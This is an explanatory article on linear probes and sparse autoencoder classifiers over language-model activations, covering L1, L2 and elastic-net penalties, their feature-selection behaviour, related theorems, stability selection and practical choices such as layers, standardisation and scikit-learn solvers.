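# Linear probes and sparse autoencoder classifiers in language models: L1 regularisation, accuracy and agreement

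## What are linear probes and sparse autoencoder classifiers?

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes its input from inside a neural network. When a language model (a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text) processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe uses these activations to classify the sentence, for example by whether it is hostile, whether it is true or whether it praises a film. A sparse autoencoder classifier does the same kind of task, but a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), first rewrites the activations as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands.

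Linear probing goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, some linear and some more complex, that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now runs such probes on its Gemini models. Probes are attractive because they require little extra computation, as the language model has already computed the activations they use.

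SAEs came later than linear probes and had a different purpose. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, wanted to break activations into parts that a person could understand. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no labelling tasks and found no consistent advantage for the SAE, despite early hopes that those parts would make better inputs for a classifier.

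### From a film review to a list of numbers

Suppose someone wants to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and one review reads, "The plot drags, but the two leads are a joy." The language model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a starting vector, the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The example here is Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 42 layers. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer, which is one reason researchers in this area use the model so often.

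Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "joy" can pick up something from "leads" and "plot". The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it, so the vector at any position after layer L is a running total:

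x = embedding + everything that layers 1 to L have added

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B it holds 3,584 numbers per token, according to *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024). In models of this type, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole review. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore took the last token's activation after layer 20, the layer where their ordinary probes worked best.

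Information about sentiment is more likely to lie along a direction in the residual stream than in any one of its 3,584 coordinates. A direction is a weighted mix of many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the model's weights to match, and the model would behave exactly the same with entirely different coordinates.

### The probe

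A linear probe tries to find that direction. For a yes-or-no label it is usually a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting one of two outcomes:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant. To compute w·x, the probe multiplies each number in x by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z = w·x + b into a probability p between 0 and 1. For example, a total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. If p is above 0.5, the probe labels the review positive.

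To train the probe, a researcher collects n reviews with known labels (y = 1 for positive, y = 0 for negative), runs the language model over each and stores the activations. An optimiser then searches for the w and b that make the following loss, the cross-entropy, as small as possible:

loss = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Confident mistakes add more to the loss. A negative review with p = 0.99 adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.69 for one with p = 0.5.

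This search changes only w and b. The language model's roughly nine billion weights stay fixed, so the same review produces the same activation before and after the search. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the language model itself. Alain and Bengio insisted on keeping the model fixed because a probe should not alter what it measures. They also noted that the loss is convex for a linear probe, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally good.

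### Why few labels are a problem

Labels cost money, and a project may have only a few hundred. A probe with 3,584 weights trained on 300 labelled reviews has far more unknowns than examples. Unless the reviews' activations are linearly dependent, some choice of w will produce any set of scores for the 300 reviews, so the probe can fit even randomly assigned labels. A perfect result on the training reviews is therefore no evidence that the probe detects sentiment. The weights may reflect accidents of the sample, such as positive reviews tending to be longer or to mention one actor more often.

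This is overfitting: good performance on the training examples that does not carry over to new ones. Alain and Bengio warned that it would make a probe's measurements meaningless, and suggested giving the probe fewer inputs, for example a random subset. A more common remedy is regularisation, which adds a cost on the weights:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × (cost of the weights)

With the penalty added, a large weight lowers the total loss only if it reduces the cross-entropy by more than it increases the penalty, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. An L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights and shrinks them all, while an L1 penalty uses their absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero. Researchers check whether this has worked by testing the probe on reviews they kept out of training.

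### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE offers the probe a different set of inputs. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer vector f(x), whose entries are called latents. The function σ sets most of them to zero. In early SAEs, it zeroed only negative values. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, which zeroes every value below a threshold learned separately for each latent. Each latent also has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The decoder approximates x by multiplying each direction by its latent's value, summing the results and adding a constant to get x̂.

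Ideally, the review above would activate a handful of latents with plain meanings, such as praise for acting or complaints about pace. Some latents are that specific. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Researchers work out what a latent means after training, from the texts that activate it, and some latents have no neat description.

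Training an SAE means minimising two costs together:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (cost of active latents)

Cunningham and colleagues used the sum of the latents' values as the second term in the training loss, which is an L1 penalty. Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of active latents directly. Both penalties apply to the latents during SAE training, unlike the L1 penalty on a probe's weights, which is applied later and for a different purpose. SAE training uses no labels. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of general text, with no special focus on film reviews.

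An SAE's **width** is its number of latents. The main Gemma Scope SAEs range in width from 16,384 to about a million. **L0** is the average number of latents that are active (non-zero) on a token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers SAEs with L0 settings between 10 and 150 for the newer Gemma 3 models. **Reconstruction error** is the gap between x and x̂, measured either as a mean squared difference or as the fraction of the activations' variance that the SAE fails to reproduce.

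These quantities trade off against each other. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has a mean squared error of 3.34 at an L0 of 19 and 1.98 at an L0 of 75. Widening the SAE to 65,536 latents while keeping L0 at 19 reduces the error less, to 2.69. Even very wide SAEs leave some error. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and they report only that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance.

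### The two routes

With an SAE in hand, there are two ways to get from the review to a label.

| | Raw-activation probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Route | review → activation x → probe | review → activation x → latents f(x) → probe |
| Formula | p = sigmoid(w·x + b) | p = sigmoid(v·f(x) + c) |
| Available inputs, Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 numbers, almost none of them zero | 16,384 to about a million latents, almost all of them zero |
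| What the labels determine | w and b | v and c |
| What unlabelled text determines | the language model | the language model and the SAE |
| Penalty in the logistic regressions of Kantamneni and colleagues | L2 | L1 |

In practice, an SAE probe rarely uses all the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues first selected the latents that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted the probe only to these.

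### How to score a probe

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of reviews that a probe labels correctly. But if 90 of 100 reviews are positive, a probe that labels every review positive is 90% accurate even though it can't tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which a review is labelled positive. Suppose a probe gives two positive reviews scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative reviews scores of 0.3 and 0.1. It ranks both positive reviews above both negative ones, but a threshold of 0.5 gets only three of the four labels right, while a threshold of 0.35 gets all four.

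AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both problems. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The four reviews give an AUC of 1.0, and the probe that always answers "positive" gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Kantamneni and colleagues use AUC throughout. But a classifier with an AUC of 1.0 still makes mistakes if its threshold is in the wrong place, so accuracy still matters once it has to make decisions.

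Pooling comes in because a review has many tokens and the probe must return one answer. Taking the last token alone is the simplest choice. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, and for a linear probe it makes no difference whether one averages the activations or the scores. The drawback shows when a long plot summary surrounds a single sentence of judgement, because the average dilutes the one part that counts. Max pooling keeps the highest value found at any token. This suits latents, where a high value means that some direction is strongly present, but it suits raw coordinates badly, since a rotation of the residual stream would change which values are highest. Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight. In the form that Kantamneni and colleagues used, one learned vector q sets the weights and another, v, supplies the scores:

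score = Σ softmax(q·x_t) × (v·x_t)

The sum runs over the tokens t, and the softmax function makes the weights positive and has them add up to 1.

All of these measures depend on which reviews are in the test set. Covariate shift is a change in the kind of input between training and use, while the labelling rule stays the same. For example, a probe trained on English reviews might be applied to French ones, where praise still counts as positive. Kantamneni and colleagues created such shifts by changing the language of some of their datasets. Kramár and colleagues encountered one in practice when they applied probes trained on short prompts to very long ones. A probe that relies on an accidental pattern in its training reviews can score well on held-out reviews from the same source, where the pattern still holds, and fail after a shift.

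### How could the latents help?

There is something odd about expecting an SAE to improve a classifier. The encoder computes the latents from the activation and from nothing else, so they cannot contain anything about the review that the activation lacks. Information theory makes this exact. If Y is the true label and I stands for mutual information, the data processing inequality gives

I(Y; f(x)) ≤ I(Y; x)

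The SAE can lose information about sentiment but cannot add any.

Alain and Bengio found that linear probes made fewer errors on later layers of image networks, even though later layers cannot hold more information about the picture than earlier ones. They argued that the form of the information matters as well as the amount. As an example, they compared a photograph of a lion with the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person needs the photograph to notice the lion in time to escape.

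An SAE might do something similar for sentiment, but only because of the non-linear function σ. Without σ, the latents would be a linear function of x, so any linear probe on them would be equivalent to some linear probe on x, and only the effect of the penalty could differ. Almost any activation overlaps faintly with a "praise" direction, and σ sets that faint overlap to exactly zero, so the latent is active only where the overlap is strong. If one latent tracks praise well, the probe needs only one weight, whereas a probe on raw activations has 3,584 to estimate, and a few dozen labels might be enough. Kantamneni and colleagues started from this hypothesis and expected the benefit to show under difficult conditions such as scarce data, noisy labels or covariate shift.

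The argument depends on the SAE having a suitable latent. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations on general text, so a distinction that matters for film reviews but contributes little to the size of x can end up in the reconstruction error or be split across dozens of latents. Overfitting also remains a problem, because among a million latents, some will separate 300 reviews rather well by chance, and a method that searches for the most useful latents may well pick them.

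## How does an L1 penalty select features?

An L1 penalty selects features by setting many of a probe's weights to exactly zero during training. An input whose weight is zero has no effect on the probe's output, so no separate selection step is needed.

### The penalised losses

Suppose a probe has d inputs, which may be residual-stream coordinates or SAE latents, and n labelled reviews. Write L(w, b) for the average cross-entropy over those reviews. The three usual total losses are:

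L1 (lasso): L(w, b) + λ Σ |w_j|

L2 (ridge): L(w, b) + (λ/2) Σ w_j²

Elastic net: L(w, b) + λ [α Σ |w_j| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ w_j²]

The sums run over the d inputs, and the factor of ½ only simplifies the derivatives. The number α sets the mix of L1 and L2 penalties, with α = 1 giving the lasso and α = 0 giving ridge. The penalty excludes the constant b, because b only shifts the threshold. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, used this form of the penalty for their software package glmnet.

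### When a weight stays at zero

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to one weight is

g_j = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i) x_ij

where the sum runs over the reviews, and p_i − y_i is the probe's error on review i. The derivative is large when input j tends to be high on the reviews where the probe errs in one direction.

Now suppose w_j is zero and the optimiser moves it by a small amount ε in the helpful direction. The cross-entropy falls by about |g_j| × ε, while the L1 penalty rises by λ × ε. The move lowers the total loss only if |g_j| is larger than λ. At the minimum, therefore:

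w_j = 0 requires |g_j| ≤ λ

w_j > 0 requires g_j = −λ

w_j < 0 requires g_j = +λ

Koh, Kim and Boyd (2007) derive these conditions formally in *An Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*. Because the total loss is convex, it is at its global minimum whenever the weights meet these conditions for every input and the derivative for b is zero.

With ridge, the same small move adds (λ/2) × ε² to the penalty, which is tiny when ε is small. If |g_j| = 0.1, λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the move lowers the cross-entropy by 0.001. The L1 penalty would rise by 0.002, which outweighs that gain and keeps the weight at zero, but the L2 penalty rises by only 0.00001, so the weight moves. Under ridge, a weight stays at zero only if g_j is exactly zero, which almost never happens with real data.

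### One weight at a time

The size of the surviving weights is easiest to see with a single weight and a simple quadratic loss, ½(w − ŵ)², where ŵ is the value the weight would take without a penalty. The derivative is w − ŵ. If ŵ is positive and larger than λ, setting the derivative to −λ gives w = ŵ − λ. If |ŵ| is no larger than λ, the weight stays at zero. The two cases combine into a rule called soft thresholding:

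lasso: w = sign(ŵ) × max(|ŵ| − λ, 0)

ridge: w = ŵ / (1 + λ)

The elastic net does both, soft thresholding by αλ and then dividing by 1 + (1 − α)λ. With λ = 0.2, the results for three weights are:

| Unpenalised weight | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.727 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.182 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.083 | 0 |

Lasso shrinks every weight by the same amount, while ridge divides every weight by the same number. Ridge therefore keeps the first two weights in their original ratio of 3 to 1, and lasso changes it to 7 to 1. Ridge's division doesn't affect the ranking of the reviews, so the AUC stays the same, but lasso can change which of two reviews scores higher.

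The cross-entropy isn't quadratic, and a probe has many weights, so Friedman and colleagues fit a quadratic approximation around the current weights, update one weight at a time by soft thresholding, and repeat until the weights stop changing. In each update, ŵ reflects only what the other inputs leave unexplained.

### Which input enters first?

With a large enough λ, every weight is zero. As λ falls, inputs enter the probe, and with balanced classes it is easy to work out which one comes first. If half the reviews are positive and all weights are zero, the best b is also zero, so p = 0.5 for every review. The error is then +0.5 on each negative review and −0.5 on each positive one, which gives

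g_j = ¼ × (mean of input j over negative reviews − mean over positive reviews)

The first input to enter is the one with the largest difference between class means. It enters when λ drops below a quarter of that difference, a value Koh and colleagues call λmax. If the largest difference is 1.2 standard deviations, λmax is 0.3. Standardising the inputs (rescaling each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) prevents an input from entering early just because its values are large.

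Kantamneni and colleagues also ranked latents by the difference between classes before fitting their SAE probes. The lasso follows such a ranking only for its first choice. Once the first input has a weight, the probe's errors change, and the derivatives for the other inputs reflect only the remaining errors. A near-copy of the first input may then keep a weight of zero, while an input with a smaller class difference gets a nonzero weight because it helps on other reviews.

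How many inputs survive depends on the data as well as on λ. Koh and colleagues counted the non-zero weights on four standard datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs | Examples | λ = 0.5 λmax | 0.1 λmax | 0.05 λmax | 0.01 λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia (gene activity) | 7,129 | 38 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| Colon tumour (gene activity) | 2,000 | 62 | 7 | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 24 |
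| Spambase | 57 | 4,061 | 8 | 28 | 38 | 52 |

An L1 penalty doesn't guarantee that a classifier will use few inputs. The leukaemia classifier never used more than 18 of its 7,129 inputs, but the spam classifier used 52 of its 57 at the weakest penalty. Researchers usually choose the penalty's strength by testing on held-out examples.

### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Soft thresholding works on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of coordinates. If the unpenalised weights contain a signal of size 1 in one coordinate, a threshold of 0.2 reduces it to 0.8. If the coordinates are then rotated so that the same signal is spread evenly over 100 of them, each holds 0.1, because rotation preserves length and 100 × 0.1² = 1. The same threshold now sets all 100 weights to zero. A threshold of 0.05 would keep half of the signal, but would also leave nonzero weights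 wherever noise in the other coordinates is larger than 0.05.

Ridge shrinks the weights by the same proportion in both cases. The single weight becomes 1/1.2, or about 0.83. The 100 small weights become about 0.083 each, which also gives a combined length of about 0.83. Before shrinkage, the sum of squared weights is 1 in both cases, while the sum of absolute weights is 1 for the single weight and 10 for the 100 small ones.

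Choosing a penalty therefore means making an assumption about the task. Friedman and colleagues explain that, in Bayesian terms, ridge suits tasks where many inputs all have non-zero weights drawn from a normal distribution. The lasso corresponds to a Laplace distribution, in which most weights are close to zero and a few are larger.

### Ng's theorem

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied how much this difference can increase the number of labelled examples needed. He proved one result in favour of L1 and one against a large family of methods that includes L2.

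The result for L1 assumes that every input lies between −1 and 1, and that some good probe exists which uses only r of the d inputs, with no weight larger than K. The researcher trains on one part of the labelled examples and chooses the penalty on the rest. To come within ε of the good probe's cross-entropy, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is then enough to have a number of examples that grows as

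log d × (a polynomial in r, K, 1/ε and log(1/δ))

Because of the logarithm, adding many irrelevant inputs only slightly increases the number of training examples needed. Going from an SAE with 16,384 latents to one with about a million multiplies the number of inputs by 64 but its logarithm by only 1.4. However, the theorem doesn't specify the polynomial, so it doesn't show whether 300 reviews are enough.

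The negative result applies to any method that is rotationally invariant, meaning that rotating the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Ridge logistic regression has this property because applying a rotation to both x and w changes neither w·x nor the sum of squared weights. Unpenalised logistic regression, support vector machines with the common kernels, and neural networks trained from the usual random starting weights also have it. Ng proved that for every such method there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether a single input exceeds a threshold, but the method needs a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε to reach an error rate of ε.

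The proof starts from linear classification problems in d dimensions that are known to require that many examples from any method. We can rotate the data in such a problem so that the direction that determines the label lines up with the first coordinate, which leaves one relevant input and d − 1 irrelevant ones. A method that can exploit this would need few examples, but a rotationally invariant method makes the same predictions as before the rotation, so it needs as many examples as before.

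Ng also ran simulations with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 normally distributed inputs, setting aside 30% of the examples to choose the penalty. With one relevant input, the L1 classifier's error stayed low even at 1,000 inputs, while the L2 classifier's error rose quickly towards 0.5, which is chance. L1 also did clearly better with three relevant inputs, and when each input's true weight was half that of the one before.

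A worst-case theorem might say little about ordinary data, but later work found similar gaps under less contrived conditions. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012) considers inputs that vary independently within fixed limits, and finds that L2 still needs examples in proportion to d where L1 needs them in proportion to log d. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied logistic regression with more examples than inputs, where one might expect the problem to disappear. They measured the excess risk, which is the cross-entropy above the best achievable:

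rotationally invariant methods: at least of order (d − 1)/n

a method that favours sparse weights: at most of order s log d / n

Here, s is the number of relevant inputs. With 10 relevant inputs out of 3,584, s log d is about 82, compared with 3,583 for d − 1, although unknown constants multiply both. The result assumes independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance. Instead of using the lasso, the better method writes each weight as a product of two numbers, trains both by gradient descent and stops early.

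All these advantages depend on only a few inputs being relevant. Helmbold and Long (2012), in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables*, analysed a case where many inputs each agree with the label only slightly more often than chance. A classifier that uses many irrelevant inputs in order to include the weakly relevant ones can then reduce its error towards zero. Any classifier that excludes irrelevant inputs, including weighted voting with an L1 penalty, has an error that stays above a fixed level.

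### Residual coordinates and latents

Raw activations give little reason to expect a few relevant coordinates. Elhage and colleagues' point that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model comes down to one line of algebra, which *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out. Write the activation as a row vector x, let Q be a rotation and let W be the weights that read x in the next layer. Then

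(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

since QQᵀ is the identity. Normalisation between x and W could get in the way, but a common kind, RMSNorm, gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it, as *ARO* (2026) notes.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that certain coordinates do become special in practice and attributes this to training with Adam, a standard optimiser whose updates depend on the choice of axes. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that such coordinates have unusual statistics, but that earlier work had not established what kind of direction they pick out. An unusual coordinate may have nothing to do with sentiment.

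*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It compares nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, whose residual streams differed by what looked like random rotations. An SAE trained on one copy failed completely on another, but reproduced 85% to 99% of the variance once the researchers had undone the rotation. A randomly rotated sentiment direction will usually involve nearly all the coordinates. In Gemma 2 9B, a direction of length 1 spread evenly over all 3,584 coordinates has an absolute weight of about 0.017 on each, for a total of about 60. An L1 penalty pushes the probe away from that direction and towards a sparser one that fits the reviews less well. Ng's guarantee for L1 still holds, but r is now 3,584, which makes it of no practical use. On this reasoning, L1 should have no general advantage over L2 on raw activations, though only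 experiments can settle this.

Latents are different because SAE training fixes their axes. The function σ acts on each latent separately, and the sparsity penalty favours having few active latents, so an arbitrary rotation would ruin the sparsity. If one latent tracks praise, a sentiment probe on latents comes close to meeting the conditions of Ng's theorem, once the values are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

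But sparse latents do not guarantee sparse weights. SAE training makes few latents active on any one token, whereas the theorem requires that few latents matter for the label across all the reviews. One review might activate 50 latents and the next a different 50. If sentiment depends slightly on each of several thousand latents, the task is closer to the one Helmbold and Long analysed, and a short list of latents will miss much of the information about sentiment.

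### Correlated inputs and the elastic net

The lasso's choice of inputs can be arbitrary even when it predicts well. Suppose two latents are exact copies and the probe needs a combined weight of 0.6 on them. Putting 0.6 on one and 0 on the other gives an L1 penalty of 0.6, and so does putting 0.3 on each. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that the lasso has no unique solution in this case. Ridge penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 0.36 for the uneven split and 0.18 for the even one, so it divides the weight equally.

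Exact copies are rare, but the lasso also tends to keep one of several highly correlated inputs and drop the others. A zero weight is therefore poor evidence that a latent is irrelevant, because the lasso may have kept a near-copy instead. Zou and Hastie also point out that in linear regression with more inputs than examples, the lasso keeps at most as many inputs as there are examples.

They proposed the elastic net to deal with both problems. Its L2 part makes the even split cheaper, and allows the method to keep more inputs than there are examples. For two inputs whose weights have the same sign, they proved that the difference between the weights, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes, is at most

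√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the inputs and λ₂ is the strength of the L2 part. The bound is 1/λ₂ at a correlation of 0.5, falls to 0.2/λ₂ at 0.98, and reaches zero for identical inputs. The price is a longer list of inputs.

The elastic net also shrinks the weights twice, once through each penalty. Zou and Hastie found that this hurt prediction in linear regression, and they corrected it by multiplying the fitted weights by 1 + λ₂. In the worked example above, λ₂ is 0.1, so the correction turns 0.727 back into 0.8.

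### Refitting on the selected inputs

The lasso removes some weights and shrinks the rest. In the example, the penalty that removes the −0.1 weight also reduces the useful 0.9 weight to 0.7 and the 0.3 weight to 0.1. A weaker penalty would restore these two weights but let more noise back in.

A simple way round this is to use the lasso only to choose the inputs, then fit a new logistic regression on them with no penalty or a light L2 penalty. In the one-weight example, an unpenalised refit returns the two nonzero weights to 0.9 and 0.3 and leaves the third at zero.

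Refitting can give too much weight to an input that was selected by chance, because the penalty no longer shrinks its weight and the refit uses the same reviews that made it look useful. Using separate reviews for selection and refitting avoids this, but leaves fewer for each. An unpenalised logistic regression also has no finite solution if the selected inputs separate the training classes perfectly, because larger weights always bring the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. A light L2 penalty fixes that.

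### Stability selection

Refitting does not stop the selected inputs from changing from sample to sample. With a few hundred reviews, replacing some of them can change which of two similarly predictive latents the lasso selects. A single run of the lasso also tends to select too many inputs, according to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022).

In *Stability Selection* (2008), Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed repeating the selection on many random parts of the data. In a common version, a researcher draws 100 random subsamples, each containing half the examples, and runs the lasso on each. They then count how often each input receives a non-zero weight and keep the inputs whose frequency is above a threshold. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) reports that Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9. A latent selected in 85 of the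 100 runs would pass a threshold of 0.8, while one selected in 40 would fail even at 0.6.

The repeated fits take little compute once the activations are stored. Friedman and colleagues computed lasso solutions at 100 penalty strengths in under a second, on data with 72 examples and 3,571 inputs.

The method puts an upper limit on the expected number of irrelevant inputs selected. The original proof assumes that all irrelevant inputs are equally likely to be selected and that the lasso does better than random guessing. Neither assumption is certain to hold for latents, some of which are active far more often than others. In *Variable selection with error control* (2011), Shah and Samworth draw the subsamples in non-overlapping pairs and obtain limits that need neither assumption.

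Stability selection can still miss latents that are near-copies of each other. If two latents carry the same information and the lasso picks one of them in every run, each about half the time, both have a frequency near 0.5 and fail a threshold of 0.6. A researcher can reduce the problem by grouping similar latents first and counting how often the lasso picks any member of the group. Stability selection produces only a list of inputs, so the researcher still has to fit a classifier to them.

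## How should a probe's penalty and other settings be chosen?

A researcher should choose a probe's settings, including the layer, tokens, penalty strength and threshold, by testing the probe on labelled examples it was not trained on. The researcher can't use the training examples to choose the penalty, because the cross-entropy on them is always lowest with no penalty.

Choosing a probe's penalty and other settings takes three sets of examples. The optimiser fits the weights to the training set. The researcher compares settings on the validation set, then reports the chosen probe's performance on the test set.

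### Splitting the data

The data should be split into training and test sets before any settings are chosen, and a purely random split is often wrong. Two reviews of the same film share names and plot details. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe can score well by using those details to identify the film. All reviews of a film should therefore go in the same set, as should all pages of one document or all messages from one customer.

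Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes on GPT-4o to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their data had several answers to each of about 6,000 questions, so they let no question appear in both the training and test sets. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly describes grouping near-duplicates among 1,800 harmful and harmless prompts before the split.

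The problem is most severe when every token is an example. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained a probe on activations from single tokens of a model's written reasoning. The probe predicted whether copying an activation into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9,120 questions gave about 1.8 million activations per layer, nearly 200 per question. Activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so a random split would have put near-copies on both sides. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the activations from each question on the same side of the split.

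### Choosing the layer and the tokens

The middle layers are a sensible place to start when choosing which layer to probe. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on every layer of six models to detect ungrammatical sentences. In Gemma 2 9B, layer 18 of 42 did best, close to the layer 20 that Kantamneni and colleagues used for their 113 tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 11 of 32 did best.

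Nearby layers often give similar results. Mehrafarin and Konstas report mean AUCs of 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838 for layers 27, 29 and 31 of Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher can therefore try every fourth layer first, then test the layers around the best one.

For a probe on the last token, it helps if that token is of the same kind in every example, such as a full stop. Long texts need to be cut from the left to keep the end, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Pooling is worth testing as a separate setting. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging the activations over all tokens, after rescaling each to length 1, was much worse than using the last token.

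### Standardising the inputs

The mean and standard deviation used to standardise an input must come from the training set alone, even when standardising the validation and test sets.

Without standardisation, the penalty on an input depends on its scale. Suppose two coordinates separate the classes equally well, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 100. For a change of one standard deviation to move the probe's total by 1, the first needs a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01. The L1 penalty on the second is 100 times smaller, so the lasso will select it first. Its L2 penalty is 10,000 times smaller.

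Coordinates like this do occur. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report that a single direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied, and they trace that direction to a few huge values.

Standardising does not help when a coordinate is huge in only a few examples. For example, if a coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1 across 299 reviews but a value of 1,000 in one other review, its overall standard deviation is about 58. Dividing by 58 shrinks the ordinary variation to less than 0.02, so any useful signal in that variation needs a weight 58 times larger, and the penalty will probably remove it. Such values tend to occur in the first token and any special tokens, so leaving these out is safer when pooling over tokens, although Delisle and Tan found that this solves the problem only in some models.

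Subtracting the mean from SAE latents would turn their many zeros into non-zero numbers and use far more memory. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* instead divides each latent by its root mean square on the training data. Skipping the subtraction doesn't change the fitted probe as long as the penalty doesn't apply to the constant b, which absorbs the difference.

### What C means

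Many researchers fit probes with scikit-learn, a Python library, which sets the penalty through a number called C. Its logistic regression minimises

C × (sum of the cross-entropy over n examples) + cost of the weights

Dividing by C × n gives the average cross-entropy plus 1/(C × n) times the cost. In terms of the λ used so far:

λ = 1/(C × n)

A larger C therefore means a weaker penalty. For a fixed C, the penalty also weakens as the sample grows. With C = 1, λ is 0.01 for 100 reviews and 0.0001 for 10,000. Some weakening is reasonable, since a larger sample is harder to overfit, but 1/n may not be the right rate for a given task.

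The best penalty strength depends on the scale of the inputs too. If every input is ten times larger, the weights can be ten times smaller for the same predictions, which divides the L1 penalty by 10 and the L2 penalty by 100. Tillman and Mossing found C = 0.001 broadly best for raw activations and C = 0.1 for latents. With 8,000 training examples these would be λ = 0.125 and λ = 0.00125, but neither value is a safe default for another model or layer. Papers also write the penalty differently. Wang and colleagues omit the factor of ½ in front of the squared weights, so a value of 1 in their formula equals λ = 2 here.

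A sweep of L1 penalties should start at λmax and go down, because any larger penalty leaves the probe with no inputs. For balanced classes, λmax is a quarter of the largest difference between class means. For a standardised input that difference can't exceed 2, a value it reaches when every positive review has the value 1 and every negative one −1, so λmax is at most 0.5. With 1,000 training reviews, any C below 0.002 therefore gives a lasso probe with no inputs.

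### Solvers and convergence

The usual solver for L2 is lbfgs, scikit-learn's default. It uses the gradient over all examples at each step and estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier steps. It needs a smooth loss, so it can't handle the L1 penalty, which has a corner at zero. The saga solver can, because it takes small steps based on one example at a time and soft-thresholds the weights after each step. Tillman and Mossing used lbfgs for raw activations, with a tolerance of 0.0001, and saga for latents, with a looser one of 0.001. A third solver, liblinear, handles both penalties and suits small datasets, but it also penalises b.

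Scikit-learn prints a warning when a solver reaches its limit on iterations before meeting the tolerance. There are other signs of trouble:

- The weights, or the number of non-zero weights, change when the researcher doubles the iteration limit.
- The training cross-entropy rises as the penalty gets weaker, which is impossible at the true minimum.
- Two runs of saga with different random seeds end at different losses.

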